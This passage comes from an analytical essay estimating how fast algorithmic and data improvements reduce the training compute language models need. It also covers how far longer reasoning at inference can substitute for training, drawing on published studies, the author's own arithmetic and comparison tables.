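A model that takes less compute to train is not always cheaper to run. As a check on his results, Scher compares two models that Alibaba released seven and a half months apart, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The later model took about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher, but it cost more to use because its price per token was similar and its answers used far more tokens. Price is an imperfect guide to compute here. The later model has only about 3 billion active parameters, against 72 billion for the earlier one, so by the 2P formula it uses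 about a 24th of the compute per token (own arithmetic).

### Rates estimated from released models

The first estimates of this kind came from image recognition. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu found that better algorithms doubled effective compute about every nine months, with a 95% interval from under four months to over two years.

Ho and colleagues (2024) applied a similar method to language models. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that had been tested on predicting text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They fitted a scaling law in which effective parameters and data grow exponentially with time. The compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The widely quoted figure that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year comes from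 this result.

Between 2014 and 2023, this rate would compound to about a 22,000-fold gain, while physical training compute grew about a millionfold. Ho and colleagues did not directly observe a saving of that size anywhere in their data. Better algorithms and larger training runs also tended to arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate. They assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, an economist, has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and Ho accepts that the true growth might be as much as nine times slower. The study covers only pre-training.

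Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had to solve a different problem. Models soon reach the top of any one test, so no single test covers many years. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale of capability, using the fact that many models had taken several of the same tests. They estimated the rate of progress from it in three steps:

1. Within a family of models that share a training method and differ in size, they measured how much capability rises with compute. On average, multiplying compute by 2.7 added 0.168 units.
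2. They subtracted this effect of compute from the score of each model, leaving a measure of the quality of its algorithms and data. Among frontier models, this remainder rose by 0.297 units a year.
3. They calculated how much extra compute would have bought the same rise, which is e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times a year.

The weak point is the first step, which relies on 12 models from three generations of Meta's LLaMA family. The first generation alone gives a 5-fold improvement a year, the second gives 4-fold, and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20-fold. Extra compute appears to help less in LLaMA 3.1, so algorithms account for more of the overall improvement in the calculation. Across the three generations, the plausible range runs from no progress to a 50-fold improvement a year.

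Scher's method has fewer steps. He took training compute from Epoch AI's database and scores from the Intelligence Index, which averaged ten benchmarks at the time and is run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. For each score level, he picked out each model that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line through these models. The median line implies that the compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold per year between 2023 and 2025, and his weighted average implies a fall of nearly 60-fold per year.

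The lines for individual levels range from 2 to 30,000 times a year. The highest is for a level first reached by Grok 3, which xAI built with a great deal of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it with far less about a week later, too soon for algorithmic progress to explain the difference. In the discussion under *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, one critic attributed the high result to Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model. Scher repeated the analysis without them, and the median stayed at 16 while the weighted average fell to 44. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the method unreliable. The critic nevertheless forecast that the compute needed to match one efficient model would fall 13-fold in the year to September 2026, not far below Scher's central estimate of 20.

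There are two reasons to think the figure is too high. The method always selects the model with the least compute, so any model whose compute Epoch underestimated pulls the line down. Scher also used reasoning models at their highest setting, so some of the apparent saving in training compute is extra compute at inference. He considers this a minor problem because he is interested in whether someone can obtain a dangerous capability at all, and a single task usually costs little. It is a much larger problem for estimating how many instances can run, because longer reasoning reduces that number.

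Ho's guide collects these and other estimates, whose ranges together span 1.1 to 300 times a year. His own best guess, counting all stages of training, is about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though he says his answer could vary from day to day. He also led both of the studies above, so his guess doesn't independently confirm them. The guide also makes a simpler comparison between OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3, which took about the same amount of training compute. Gpt-oss-20b does far better on a broad exam of academic knowledge, which implies a lower rate of 2 to 5 times a year.

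### How much of the gain depends on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the causes of the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small transformers and removed or replaced one improvement at a time, such as the method for adjusting the parameters or marking word order. Most changes were worth less than a factor of two. They also compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading design before 2017, which reads a text one token at a time. All the improvements together, including the switch from LSTM to transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with generous allowances for improvements they had not tested, the total gain stayed below 100-fold.

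They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and a 29th to reach a better one. The compute-equivalent gain therefore depends on compute, and quoting it as one number leaves out the scale at which it was measured.

A short derivation shows why. Suppose the old method uses compute C and its reducible error falls in proportion to C^−a, while the new method's error falls faster, with an exponent of −b. To match the old method, the new one needs compute proportional to C^(a/b). The gain is the old method's compute divided by the new one's, so it grows in proportion to C^(1−a/b). If a/b were two thirds, a value chosen only for illustration, every thousandfold increase in compute would make the gain ten times larger without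 any new algorithmic improvements.

When extrapolated to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, the estimated efficiency gain from switching from LSTMs to early transformers is a factor of 352. The Chinchilla rule for balancing parameters and data contributes another factor of 3.7, and all other improvements together contribute about 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360, or 2.1 times a year since 2012. The first two gains, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total measured in orders of magnitude. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a very small training run, the same improvements give a gain of only about 20, or 31% a year (own arithmetic).

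If this is right, past rates of efficiency growth are a poor basis for extrapolation unless training compute keeps growing. A forecaster who projects slower growth in chips but leaves algorithmic progress at its old rate would expect human-level AI too early. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme model in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by the available training compute. In that model, even a sudden leap in algorithms could not raise capability past the limit without more hardware.

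The measured rate of improvement also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. These models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. A steep trend relative to an old method therefore does not show that developers are finding better methods than the ones they already use.

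Efficiency gains that rely on scale also help less with catching up, because they shrink as a developer uses smaller training runs to reach a fixed capability. This gives some reason to doubt that better architectures alone would let very small models reach human level soon after a large one does. Ho and colleagues (2024) warned that they had no compelling evidence for such savings.

However, the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the conclusion is extrapolated to runs about 100,000 times larger, so small errors in the exponents matter a great deal. Ho's guide quotes an earlier version of the work that gave a gain of over 20,000 at 10²³ FLOP. Researchers have also spent much less effort tuning large LSTMs than large transformers, which may exaggerate the difference. The experiments also leave out everything since 2023, including the training of reasoning models. Ho observes that capabilities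 kept improving over the year before his guide without much growth in training compute. This is hard to explain by scale-dependent gains, and he thinks better data explain it more easily.

### Better data and distillation

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the measured gain has come from better training data. Llama 2 was trained largely on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training data included vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, chosen to improve the skills that benchmarks measure. Llama 2 is probably better at predicting text such as obscure old forum posts, which benchmarks don't measure.

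The measured rate therefore depends on which abilities the test covers, as *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) also notes. This matters for human-level AI because gains from data aimed at particular skills may not extend to a profession that lacks suitable data. Efficiency would then improve faster on benchmarks than at professional work.

Patel and Han tried to separate the effects of data and algorithms. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published training method and one public text collection, trained models on different combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text gave a 12.0-fold gain, and switching methods gave a 3.7-fold gain. Measured jointly, the improvement was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years (own arithmetic). That is much less than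 the 44-fold gain from multiplying the two, and only a little more than the gain from data alone.

They expect their rate to be lower than the true one at the frontier, because their training runs were tiny and left out synthetic data and text written by paid experts. Some methods that added little efficiency in the experiment also serve other purposes, such as keeping very large training runs from failing. But their rate could instead be too high, because small models have limited capacity and may therefore benefit more than large ones from careful selection of text. Selection also draws on a finite supply of text, since most of the collections were subsets of the same web crawl.

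Comparing models at the level of GPT-2 gives a similar rate. Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later, a small project called nanochat spent $73 to train a model that matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, suggests how this 600-fold saving might break down: a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from engineering. The split is a guess, but if the hardware factor is about right, the other factors together reduced the cost 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9 times a year (own arithmetic).

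The essay also questions Amodei's 2025 guess that algorithmic efficiency improves about fourfold a year. A company might run its chips at 60% of their theoretical speed, then buy many more and find that the larger cluster reaches only 40%. If its engineers get back to 60%, the company could reasonably record a 1.5-fold software improvement, whereas an outsider would see the same utilisation on more chips. A forecast that multiplies the company's figure by the growth in chips would count the same gain twice.

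Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a "teacher" model that took more compute to train, also distorts the measurements. Researchers usually count only the compute used to train the new model and leave out the teacher's. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho describes, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute. A dataset containing such models will show very fast catch-up progress. But as Ho points out, distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities without giving access to higher ones. It cannot bring forward the first human-level system in the same way, because it needs a capable teacher.

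Once human-level AI exists, distillation can raise the number of instances, though perhaps by a much smaller factor than it reduces training compute. DistilBERT had 40% fewer parameters than its teacher, so by the 2P formula the same chips could run about 1.7 times as many copies, although training compute fell more than thirtyfold (own arithmetic).

### Which rate to use

The estimates imply very different waiting times for a tenfold saving in training compute.

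| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Stated range | Years to save one OOM (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small experiments, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 | 5.1 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extrapolated to 2023 compute | 2.1 | none for the annual rate | 3.1 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 (recalculated on newer data) | 2.1 |
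| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Frontier models, mostly pre-training | 6 | 1–50 | 1.3 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10 | 2–50 | 1.0 |
| MIRI | Overall view of catch-up progress | 20 | 2–200 | 0.8 |

Patel and Han's narrow range reflects only the noise in their own experiment, so it shouldn't count as greater certainty about the frontier. The low figures leave out much of what developers now do, while distillation and longer reasoning raise the highest one. For estimating the date of human-level AI, a 3- to 10-fold improvement a year seems the most defensible rate if training compute keeps growing. If that growth stops, a rate closer to the results at small, fixed scales would be a safer assumption.

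These rates all measure training compute, so they don't directly measure how fast the number of instances grows. If a tenfold saving comes equally from parameters and data, each falls by a factor of about 3.2. The original cluster in the example could then run about 2.2 million instances, and the smallest sufficient cluster about 220,000 (own arithmetic). With this equal split, each tenfold gain in training efficiency multiplies the number of instances on fixed hardware by about 3.2, provided that each instance needs no more tokens than before.

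## Exchanging training compute for longer reasoning

Reasoning models need more tokens than earlier models, but they reach a given level of performance with less training compute. The exchange rate is the number of orders of magnitude (OOMs) of training compute saved by using one more OOM of inference compute, at equal performance. At a rate of 1, a model that uses ten times the inference compute matches a model trained with ten times the compute. At a rate of 0.5, it matches a model trained with 3.2 times the compute. Researchers often quote the reciprocal, the extra inference that saves one OOM of training, so 1.4 OOMs of inference for one OOM of training is a rate of about 0.7. Even a low rate can be attractive for a single problem, because one answer uses so little compute compared with training.

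### Why more tokens can stand in for training

A language model passes each token through the same fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps of computation it can do before producing the next token. Writing down intermediate results lets the model do more steps in total, because later tokens can build on earlier ones. A model that can't multiply two six-digit numbers in one pass may be able to do it digit by digit, as a person would on paper.

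A longer chain also gives the model a chance to notice and fix a mistake. This ability comes from training, so training compute and inference compute are not independent. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) took snapshots of OLMo-2-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, at different points in its pre-training and prompted each with "Wait," to make it reconsider its answers to adversarial versions of school mathematics problems. Later snapshots needed fewer tokens to solve the same number of problems. Because every snapshot had the same number of parameters, fewer tokens also meant less inference compute.

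The third reason is search. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) was at first surprised that compute during play could replace training compute so easily, when a single move uses so much less compute than training. His explanation is that training has to improve the model's choices in every position it might meet, while search only has to find a good move in the current position.

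In Jones's experiments, a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games. The win rate would be the same if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number won. A player who draws 200 numbers against an opponent's 100 has a two-thirds chance of holding the largest of the 300. Jones allows that the similarity may be a coincidence, but it suggests that extra compute in a game may work mostly by letting a player consider more strategies.

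### Sampling and checking

The same idea explains parallel sampling of language models. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is one in a thousand, that chance is 63% with 1,000 attempts and 95% with 3,000.

The number of attempts needed is roughly proportional to 1/p, so the exchange rate depends on how fast training raises p. If ten times the training compute multiplies p by ten, it saves one OOM of attempts, and the rate is 1. If the same increase raises p from one in a million to one in a thousand, it saves three OOMs of attempts, and the rate is only a third. Sampling is therefore a poor substitute for training on problems where training raises p sharply, and it does not work where p is zero (own arithmetic).

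Making many attempts also requires a way to pick out the correct one. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is correct, and a checker accepts every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of every thousand attempts, about one correct answer and ten wrong ones pass. An answer chosen at random from those that pass is right about 9% of the time, however many attempts are made (own arithmetic). A perfect checker, such as a program that verifies formal proofs, removes this limit.

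*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) found this difference in published results from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming competitions. When AlphaCode could submit only ten of its candidate programs, accuracy eventually levelled off with more samples, and sampling could save about 1 OOM of training compute for 1.45 OOMs of inference. When every candidate could be tested, the paper estimated that sampling could save 3 OOMs of training compute for 6 OOMs of inference. Testing every candidate made many more OOMs of inference useful, although the average saving per OOM of inference fell from 0.7 to 0.5 OOMs of training compute.

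The larger figure is shaky because it comes from extrapolating the fitted curve over twice the range of the data, and because accuracy levelled off in similar results for mathematics problems, even with perfect checking. Villalobos and Atkinson also expect few economically important tasks to have answers that are so easy to check, with hacking and chip design as possible exceptions.

### One long attempt or many short ones

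Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared sequential and parallel methods on high-school competition mathematics. They used a version of Google's PaLM 2 that they had trained to revise its own answers, and sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty by how often the model solved them. Spending all the compute on successive revisions worked best on easy questions, where the first attempt was usually close. Harder questions often needed a mixture of revisions and parallel samples, because revising an answer helps little if the whole approach is wrong. Choosing the mixture by difficulty matched the accuracy of parallel sampling alone with as little as a quarter of the compute.

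Newer models seem to have shifted the balance towards long single attempts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks. Each run had a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens. When a model's working text grew too long, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary and continued. It could also submit an answer, reconsider, and submit again.

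They then compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, and counted the ten as a success if any of them was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, splitting the budget raised the success rate from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the rate rose only from 63% to 65%, and the ten short runs overtook the single long one only when the total budget reached 9 to 10 million tokens. This scoring assumes that a correct answer among the ten can always be identified, so a user without the answer key would gain less.

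Newer models benefited less from splitting the budget on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, three of the four newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. *Infrathon* (2026) is a benchmark that tests how well AI agents can speed up the software that runs AI systems. With GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, one long run beat the best of several shorter runs with the same total GPU time in nine of 12 comparisons, including all four that involved a complete system. Short runs remained competitive for optimising single operations. If professional work resembles the larger tasks, most of the additional compute will have to run in sequence, so using more of it will take longer.

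### Measured exchange rates

Jones made the cleanest measurement, using the board game Hex, in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a DeepMind method in which a network learns by playing against itself and guides a search through possible moves. He saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks during training and rated them by playing them against one another. For some of the snapshots, he then varied the size of the search during play from 1 to 512 positions. On a 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute cut the inference compute needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about 15. This is an exchange rate of 0.85 orders of magnitude of training compute per order of magnitude of inference compute. The exchange ended when the search was down to one position, the minimum.

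Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended the experiment, and found that the exchange rate depends on how well the system plays. At a low level of play, saving 1 OOM of training took a little over 1.6 OOMs of extra inference. At a high level, 1.1 OOMs of extra inference could save 1.6 OOMs of training, because larger networks could not reach perfect play without search. Close to perfect play, training and inference could no longer be traded for each other, and only one combination of training and search remained efficient.

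From this and other techniques, they concluded that for most language tasks, a developer can save about 1 OOM of training compute by using 1 to 2 OOMs more inference compute, unless the task depends on specific facts or very particular skills. Tasks that involve sequential reasoning, or that split into easier parts, might allow a saving of 2 OOMs of training compute for 2 to 3 OOMs more inference compute. They did not expect combinations of these techniques to span more than 3 to 4 OOMs. But they wrote in July 2023, before the first reasoning models, and left chain of thought out of their numerical analysis because researchers had mostly just compared results with and without it.

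Ruiloba Portilla (2026) has since studied reasoning models in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a post written for a fellowship with MIRI's Technical Governance Team. He grouped published test results by training compute and tokens used, and averaged the ten best scores in each group. One group of models needed 111,300 tokens to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, while a group with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. The post describes this as 1.4 OOMs more inference, but the ratio is 14.4, or 1.16 OOMs. Each OOM of extra inference therefore replaced 0.86 OOMs of training compute, not the 0.71 that the post implies (own arithmetic).

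This comparison counts tokens, but a model with less training compute is usually smaller and uses less compute per token. If both groups followed the Chinchilla rule, the models with less training compute would have 3.2 times fewer parameters. They would then need only 4.6 times the inference compute of the others, and the rate would be about 1.5 (own arithmetic). The groups also contain models from different developers and dates, so better algorithms could explain part of the difference.

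Another approach holds the model roughly constant and measures what reasoning adds. Anson Ho and Arden Berg did this in August 2025 in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*:

1. They fitted a curve of benchmark score against pre-training compute for OpenAI's models that do not reason.
2. They took the score of a reasoning model and read off the pre-training compute that an ordinary model would need for it.
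3. They divided this by the compute of the ordinary model on which the reasoning model was probably based.

On GPQA Diamond, moving from GPT-4o to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, improved performance about as much as a ninefold increase in training compute would have. Across GPQA Diamond and two sets of competition mathematics problems, and in a similar comparison of Anthropic's models, these compute-equivalent gains ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of 10. The gains varied considerably by benchmark. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as large on one of the mathematics sets as on GPQA Diamond.

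Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with extended thinking on or off, which let Ho and Berg separate how much of this gain comes from reasoning training and how much from thinking for longer. They found that each contributed about half. If the total gain is tenfold, thinking for longer is worth a factor of about 3.2. Turning on extended thinking multiplied the model's output by 10 to 20, which gives an exchange rate of 0.4 to 0.5 (own arithmetic). Epoch AI warns that the estimates are highly uncertain. The fitted curve ignores other algorithmic progress, and nobody outside the companies knows for certain which ordinary model each reasoning model was built on.

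| Measurement | Training saved (OOMs) | Extra inference (OOMs) | Exchange rate (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, Hex | 1 | 1.2 | 0.85 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, Hex, weak play | 1 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, Hex, strong play | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, programming, ten submissions | 1 | 1.45 | 0.7 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, programming, unlimited checking | 3 | 6 | 0.5 |
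| Ruiloba Portilla, GPQA Diamond | 1 | 1.2 (tokens) | 0.86 |
| Epoch AI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on or off | 0.5 | 1–1.3 (tokens) | 0.4–0.5 |

Most of the rates fall between 0.4 and 0.9, which is surprisingly good agreement for such different settings. But they all come from games or questions with definite answers, not from anything like a professional's week of work.

### Long tasks with tools

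The 2026 studies come closer to professional work. They tested AI agents, which work through a task over many steps with tools such as a command line. The studies measured how much performance improves with very large token budgets, but they did not vary training compute, so they can't give an exchange rate.

McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at typical published budgets with scores at their own, larger budgets. The raw gains are hard to compare because some budgets grew 600-fold and others by less than 50%. Dividing each gain by the increase in budget gives a different ranking.

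| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Gain (points) | Gain per OOM (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

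The gain on TerminalBench looks small only because its budget hardly increased, and all six models were still improving at the limit. On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the first 16,000 tokens. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. Models were also scored on their best submission, even if they later replaced it with a worse one, which inflates the scores of long runs on most of the benchmarks.

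Feedback made a large difference on some of these tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25 points when the models learned whether each submission was correct, and 9 points when they did not. Professionals rarely get such immediate and reliable feedback, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to the gains in their work.

*Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed ten models on 71 research and engineering tasks, some lasting 12 hours. In its fitted curves, each doubling of the running time multiplies the score's odds (the score divided by its distance from 100%) by a constant. If that constant were 1.5, a doubling would raise a score of 50% to 60%, but a score of 90% only to 93% (own arithmetic).

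The average score rose from 38.3 to 44.9 between the early and final checkpoints, but the share of models still improving on a typical task fell from 83% to 48% over the course of the runs. The average can therefore rise even when many runs have stopped making progress. By predicting which runs were worth continuing, Zheng and colleagues could cut running time by about a third while losing 2 to 3% of the score. An owner who stops unproductive runs early can thus exchange training compute for longer reasoning at a better rate than one who gives every task the same budget.

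A longer run can even make the result worse. *Beyond Trajectory Rewards* (2026) tested three models with 30 billion parameters on difficult web searches. Two lost accuracy when they were allowed a large number of searches and other tool calls. The third, which had been trained with a reward for each step, stayed stable. How well a model uses a large budget of tool calls therefore depends partly on its training.

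### Ord's rule and where it fails

Toby Ord, in his essay for Forethought, condenses the older measurements into a rule of thumb:

- Effective OOMs = OOMs of pre-training + 0.7 × OOMs of inference

A coefficient of 0.7 means that increasing inference compute tenfold improves performance as much as increasing training compute by a factor of 10^0.7, or about 5. This value lies within the range of 0.5 to 1 that Ord takes from Jones and from Villalobos and Atkinson. By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute performs like one trained with 10^(24 + 2.8), or about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Ord warns against relying too much on such formulas.

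The rule doesn't account for the limits on how much real models gain from longer reasoning. Ruiloba Portilla found that, for models released in every half-year he examined, performance levelled off or even fell beyond some number of tokens. That number has generally grown over time. Ord notes that many techniques reach plateaus, and that researchers are finding ways to push these back. His example is OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much compute as the smaller o1-mini on a set of visual puzzles without its performance levelling off. Since o3 and o1-mini are different models, the comparison can't show that o1-mini would have reached the same score with more inference compute.

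The coefficient also varies with the task. Ord expects the largest gains where people would reason methodically, where a task takes people a long time, and where someone can verify the solution. Ho and Berg found essentially no benefit from reasoning on about a tenth of the benchmarks they examined. Reasoning models did little better than ordinary ones at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction, so the coefficient for such tasks is close to zero. Benchmarks tend to favour questions with clear answers, where reasoning helps most, so the share of real work that gains little may be larger than a tenth.

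Longer reasoning usually helps with some of a profession's tasks more than others. If it raises a model to human level at legal research but not at judging what will persuade a client, the developer still needs more training compute to reach human level at the second task.

Finally, longer reasoning is useful only if the model already has a minimum of ability. GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, would presumably fail at hard competition mathematics no matter how many tokens it produced. A modern model of the same size might do much better, but only because its developer used more compute or better methods to train it.

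McFadyen and colleagues tested five models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, with a budget of 100 million tokens. The oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, both levelled off before the limit. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have lacked the ability to get further, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. A better model is needed only when a plateau comes from a lack of ability. On the other benchmarks too, newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, while reductions in token use were less consistent.

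Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models from OpenAI, the larger trained with nine times as much compute as the smaller. On SciCode, a hard test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token. On an easier test of tool use, the smaller model gained more. These results suggest that inference substitutes for training less effectively on harder tasks, although Ruiloba Portilla concludes the opposite. If the larger model gains more from each token on hard tasks, the smaller one falls further behind as both reason for longer, so training and reasoning work better together on those tasks than as replacements for each other.

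Intuition about people supports a strict limit on how far longer reasoning can replace training. If a capable person solves a problem in a month, someone less capable who has failed at it for 20 years seems unlikely to succeed in 40. The reply is that the returns to thinking are logarithmic, so doubling the time should help little. By Ord's rule, doubling inference compute is equivalent to multiplying training compute by only 1.6 (own arithmetic). A fairer test would be whether someone who fails after 100 months could succeed after 10,000, which is much less obvious.

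The reply explains why the last 20 years added so little, but not why the first 20 failed. Twenty years is 240 times as long as a month, and by Ord's rule that much extra thinking should be equivalent to about 46 times the training compute (own arithmetic). Someone who has thought for that long without getting any closer is more likely to have reached a plateau than to be improving slowly at a logarithmic rate. The dispute is therefore about how long improvement continues, which can be measured for AI. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in the study by McFadyen and colleagues levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving with larger budgets, so one model's plateau is weak evidence of where the next will level off.

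A forecaster can reasonably use Ord's coefficient of 0.7 for one or two orders of magnitude of additional inference compute on tasks that benefit from methodical thought. Beyond that, the forecaster needs measurements of the particular task and model to justify the coefficient.

### The cheapest split between training and inference

A developer who can trade training compute for inference compute has to decide how much to trade. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* derives the split that reaches a given performance with the least total compute. Let T be the training compute, I the total inference compute over the model's period of use, and r the exchange rate.

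1. Raising I by a small fraction ε adds εI to the total.
2. At equal performance, T can then fall by the fraction rε, which saves rεT.
3. The change is worthwhile as long as rT is greater than I. If rT is smaller than I, the developer should move in the other direction.
4. Total compute is therefore lowest when I = rT.

Training should then take 1/(1 + r) of the total, and inference r/(1 + r). Epoch AI writes these shares as α/(α + β) for training and β/(α + β) for inference, where β orders of magnitude of training compute can be traded for α orders of magnitude of inference compute, so r = β/α.

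The split is 50:50 only when the exchange rate r is 1. At Ord's rate of 0.7, training should take 59% and inference 41%, and at a rate of 0.5, training should take two thirds (own arithmetic). One share would be more than ten times the other only if r were below 0.1 or above 10, far outside the measured range. The result requires only that the exchange hold near the developer's current choice, not over many OOMs.

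Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. With a rate of 1, it could use ten times as much for training and a tenth as much for inference, and serve its users equally well with 20 units instead of 101. OpenAI seemed to split its compute about evenly between training and inference at the time of the analysis. Its head, Sam Altman, said it generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Training a model on 10 trillion tokens takes about as much compute as generating 30 trillion.

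This parity between training and inference compute can fail once further training no longer reduces the inference that users need. A company at that point may still spend most of its compute on inference. The derivation also assumes that the company knows in advance how much people will use the model, and it does not account for the falling price of compute.

Because I is the total inference compute across all uses, the amount of reasoning per task that minimizes total compute depends on how many tasks the model will do. Suppose a developer trains with 10²⁶ FLOP and faces a rate of 0.7, so that I should be 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With a trillion tasks, that leaves 7 × 10¹³ FLOP for each, or 350 tokens from a model with 100 billion parameters. With a million tasks, each gets a million times as much compute (own arithmetic), and the model's performance would plateau long before it used it all. A developer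 that wants human-level work on a few valuable problems therefore has reason to rely on very long reasoning, while one that wants to serve the whole economy has reason to train a better model.

Experiments by Snell and colleagues show the same dependence on how much a model is used. They tested whether a smaller model could match one with 14 times as many parameters, trained on the same amount of data, if both had the same total compute for training and inference. By their formula, the smaller model can use about 260 times its original inference compute if it generates 0.16 times as many tokens in use as it saw in training, but only about 16 times if it generates 22 times as many (own arithmetic). Longer reasoning was generally better on easy questions or when the model would be used little, while the larger model was often better on hard questions or with heavy use. Additional inference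 compute helped very little on the hardest questions, and Snell and colleagues concluded that training and inference compute are not interchangeable one for one.

Developers who plan to sample a model repeatedly have a further reason to train a smaller model on more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) found this in experiments with models of at most 901 million parameters. The best balance between model size and training data could be quite different for a frontier model.

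## What it costs to train a model to reason

Longer reasoning reduces total training compute only if teaching the model to reason takes less compute than the reasoning saves in pre-training. Ho and Berg's central estimate is that reasoning was worth about a tenfold increase in training compute, but this counts only pre-training and leaves out the reinforcement learning that made the reasoning possible. Assuming a tenfold gain, total training compute falls 9.9-fold if the reinforcement learning took 1% as much compute as pre-training, fivefold if it took the same amount, and not at all if it took nine times as much (own arithmetic).

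### Inside a reinforcement-learning run

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, describe a run small enough to follow. They trained an open model with 14 billion parameters on 48,000 mathematics problems. The run had 200 steps, and each step had three parts:

1. The model writes 16 attempts at each of 512 problems. An attempt can be up to 16,384 tokens long.
2. A checker scores each attempt.
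3. The training procedure adjusts the parameters so that attempts that scored above the average for their problem become more likely, and the others less likely.

The whole run produces 1.6 million attempts and at most 27 billion tokens. Generating a token takes 2P FLOP and training on it takes another 6P, so the run uses at most 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Pre-training a model of this size on 10 trillion tokens would take about 280 times as much compute (own arithmetic).

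By this count, learning from the attempts takes three times as much compute as writing them. But writing can easily take more chip time, because the model produces each attempt one token at a time but can process a finished attempt all at once. If the chips reach 40% of their theoretical speed when learning and 10% when writing, writing takes 57% of the time (own arithmetic). Some of that writing is also wasted, because when all 16 attempts at a problem are right, or all are wrong, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from them.

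A single FLOP total therefore describes a reinforcement-learning run rather poorly. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides the compute into generating attempts, scoring them and updating the model. In its experiments with Qwen2.5 models, the best division depended on model size, budget and scoring method.

### One bit per attempt

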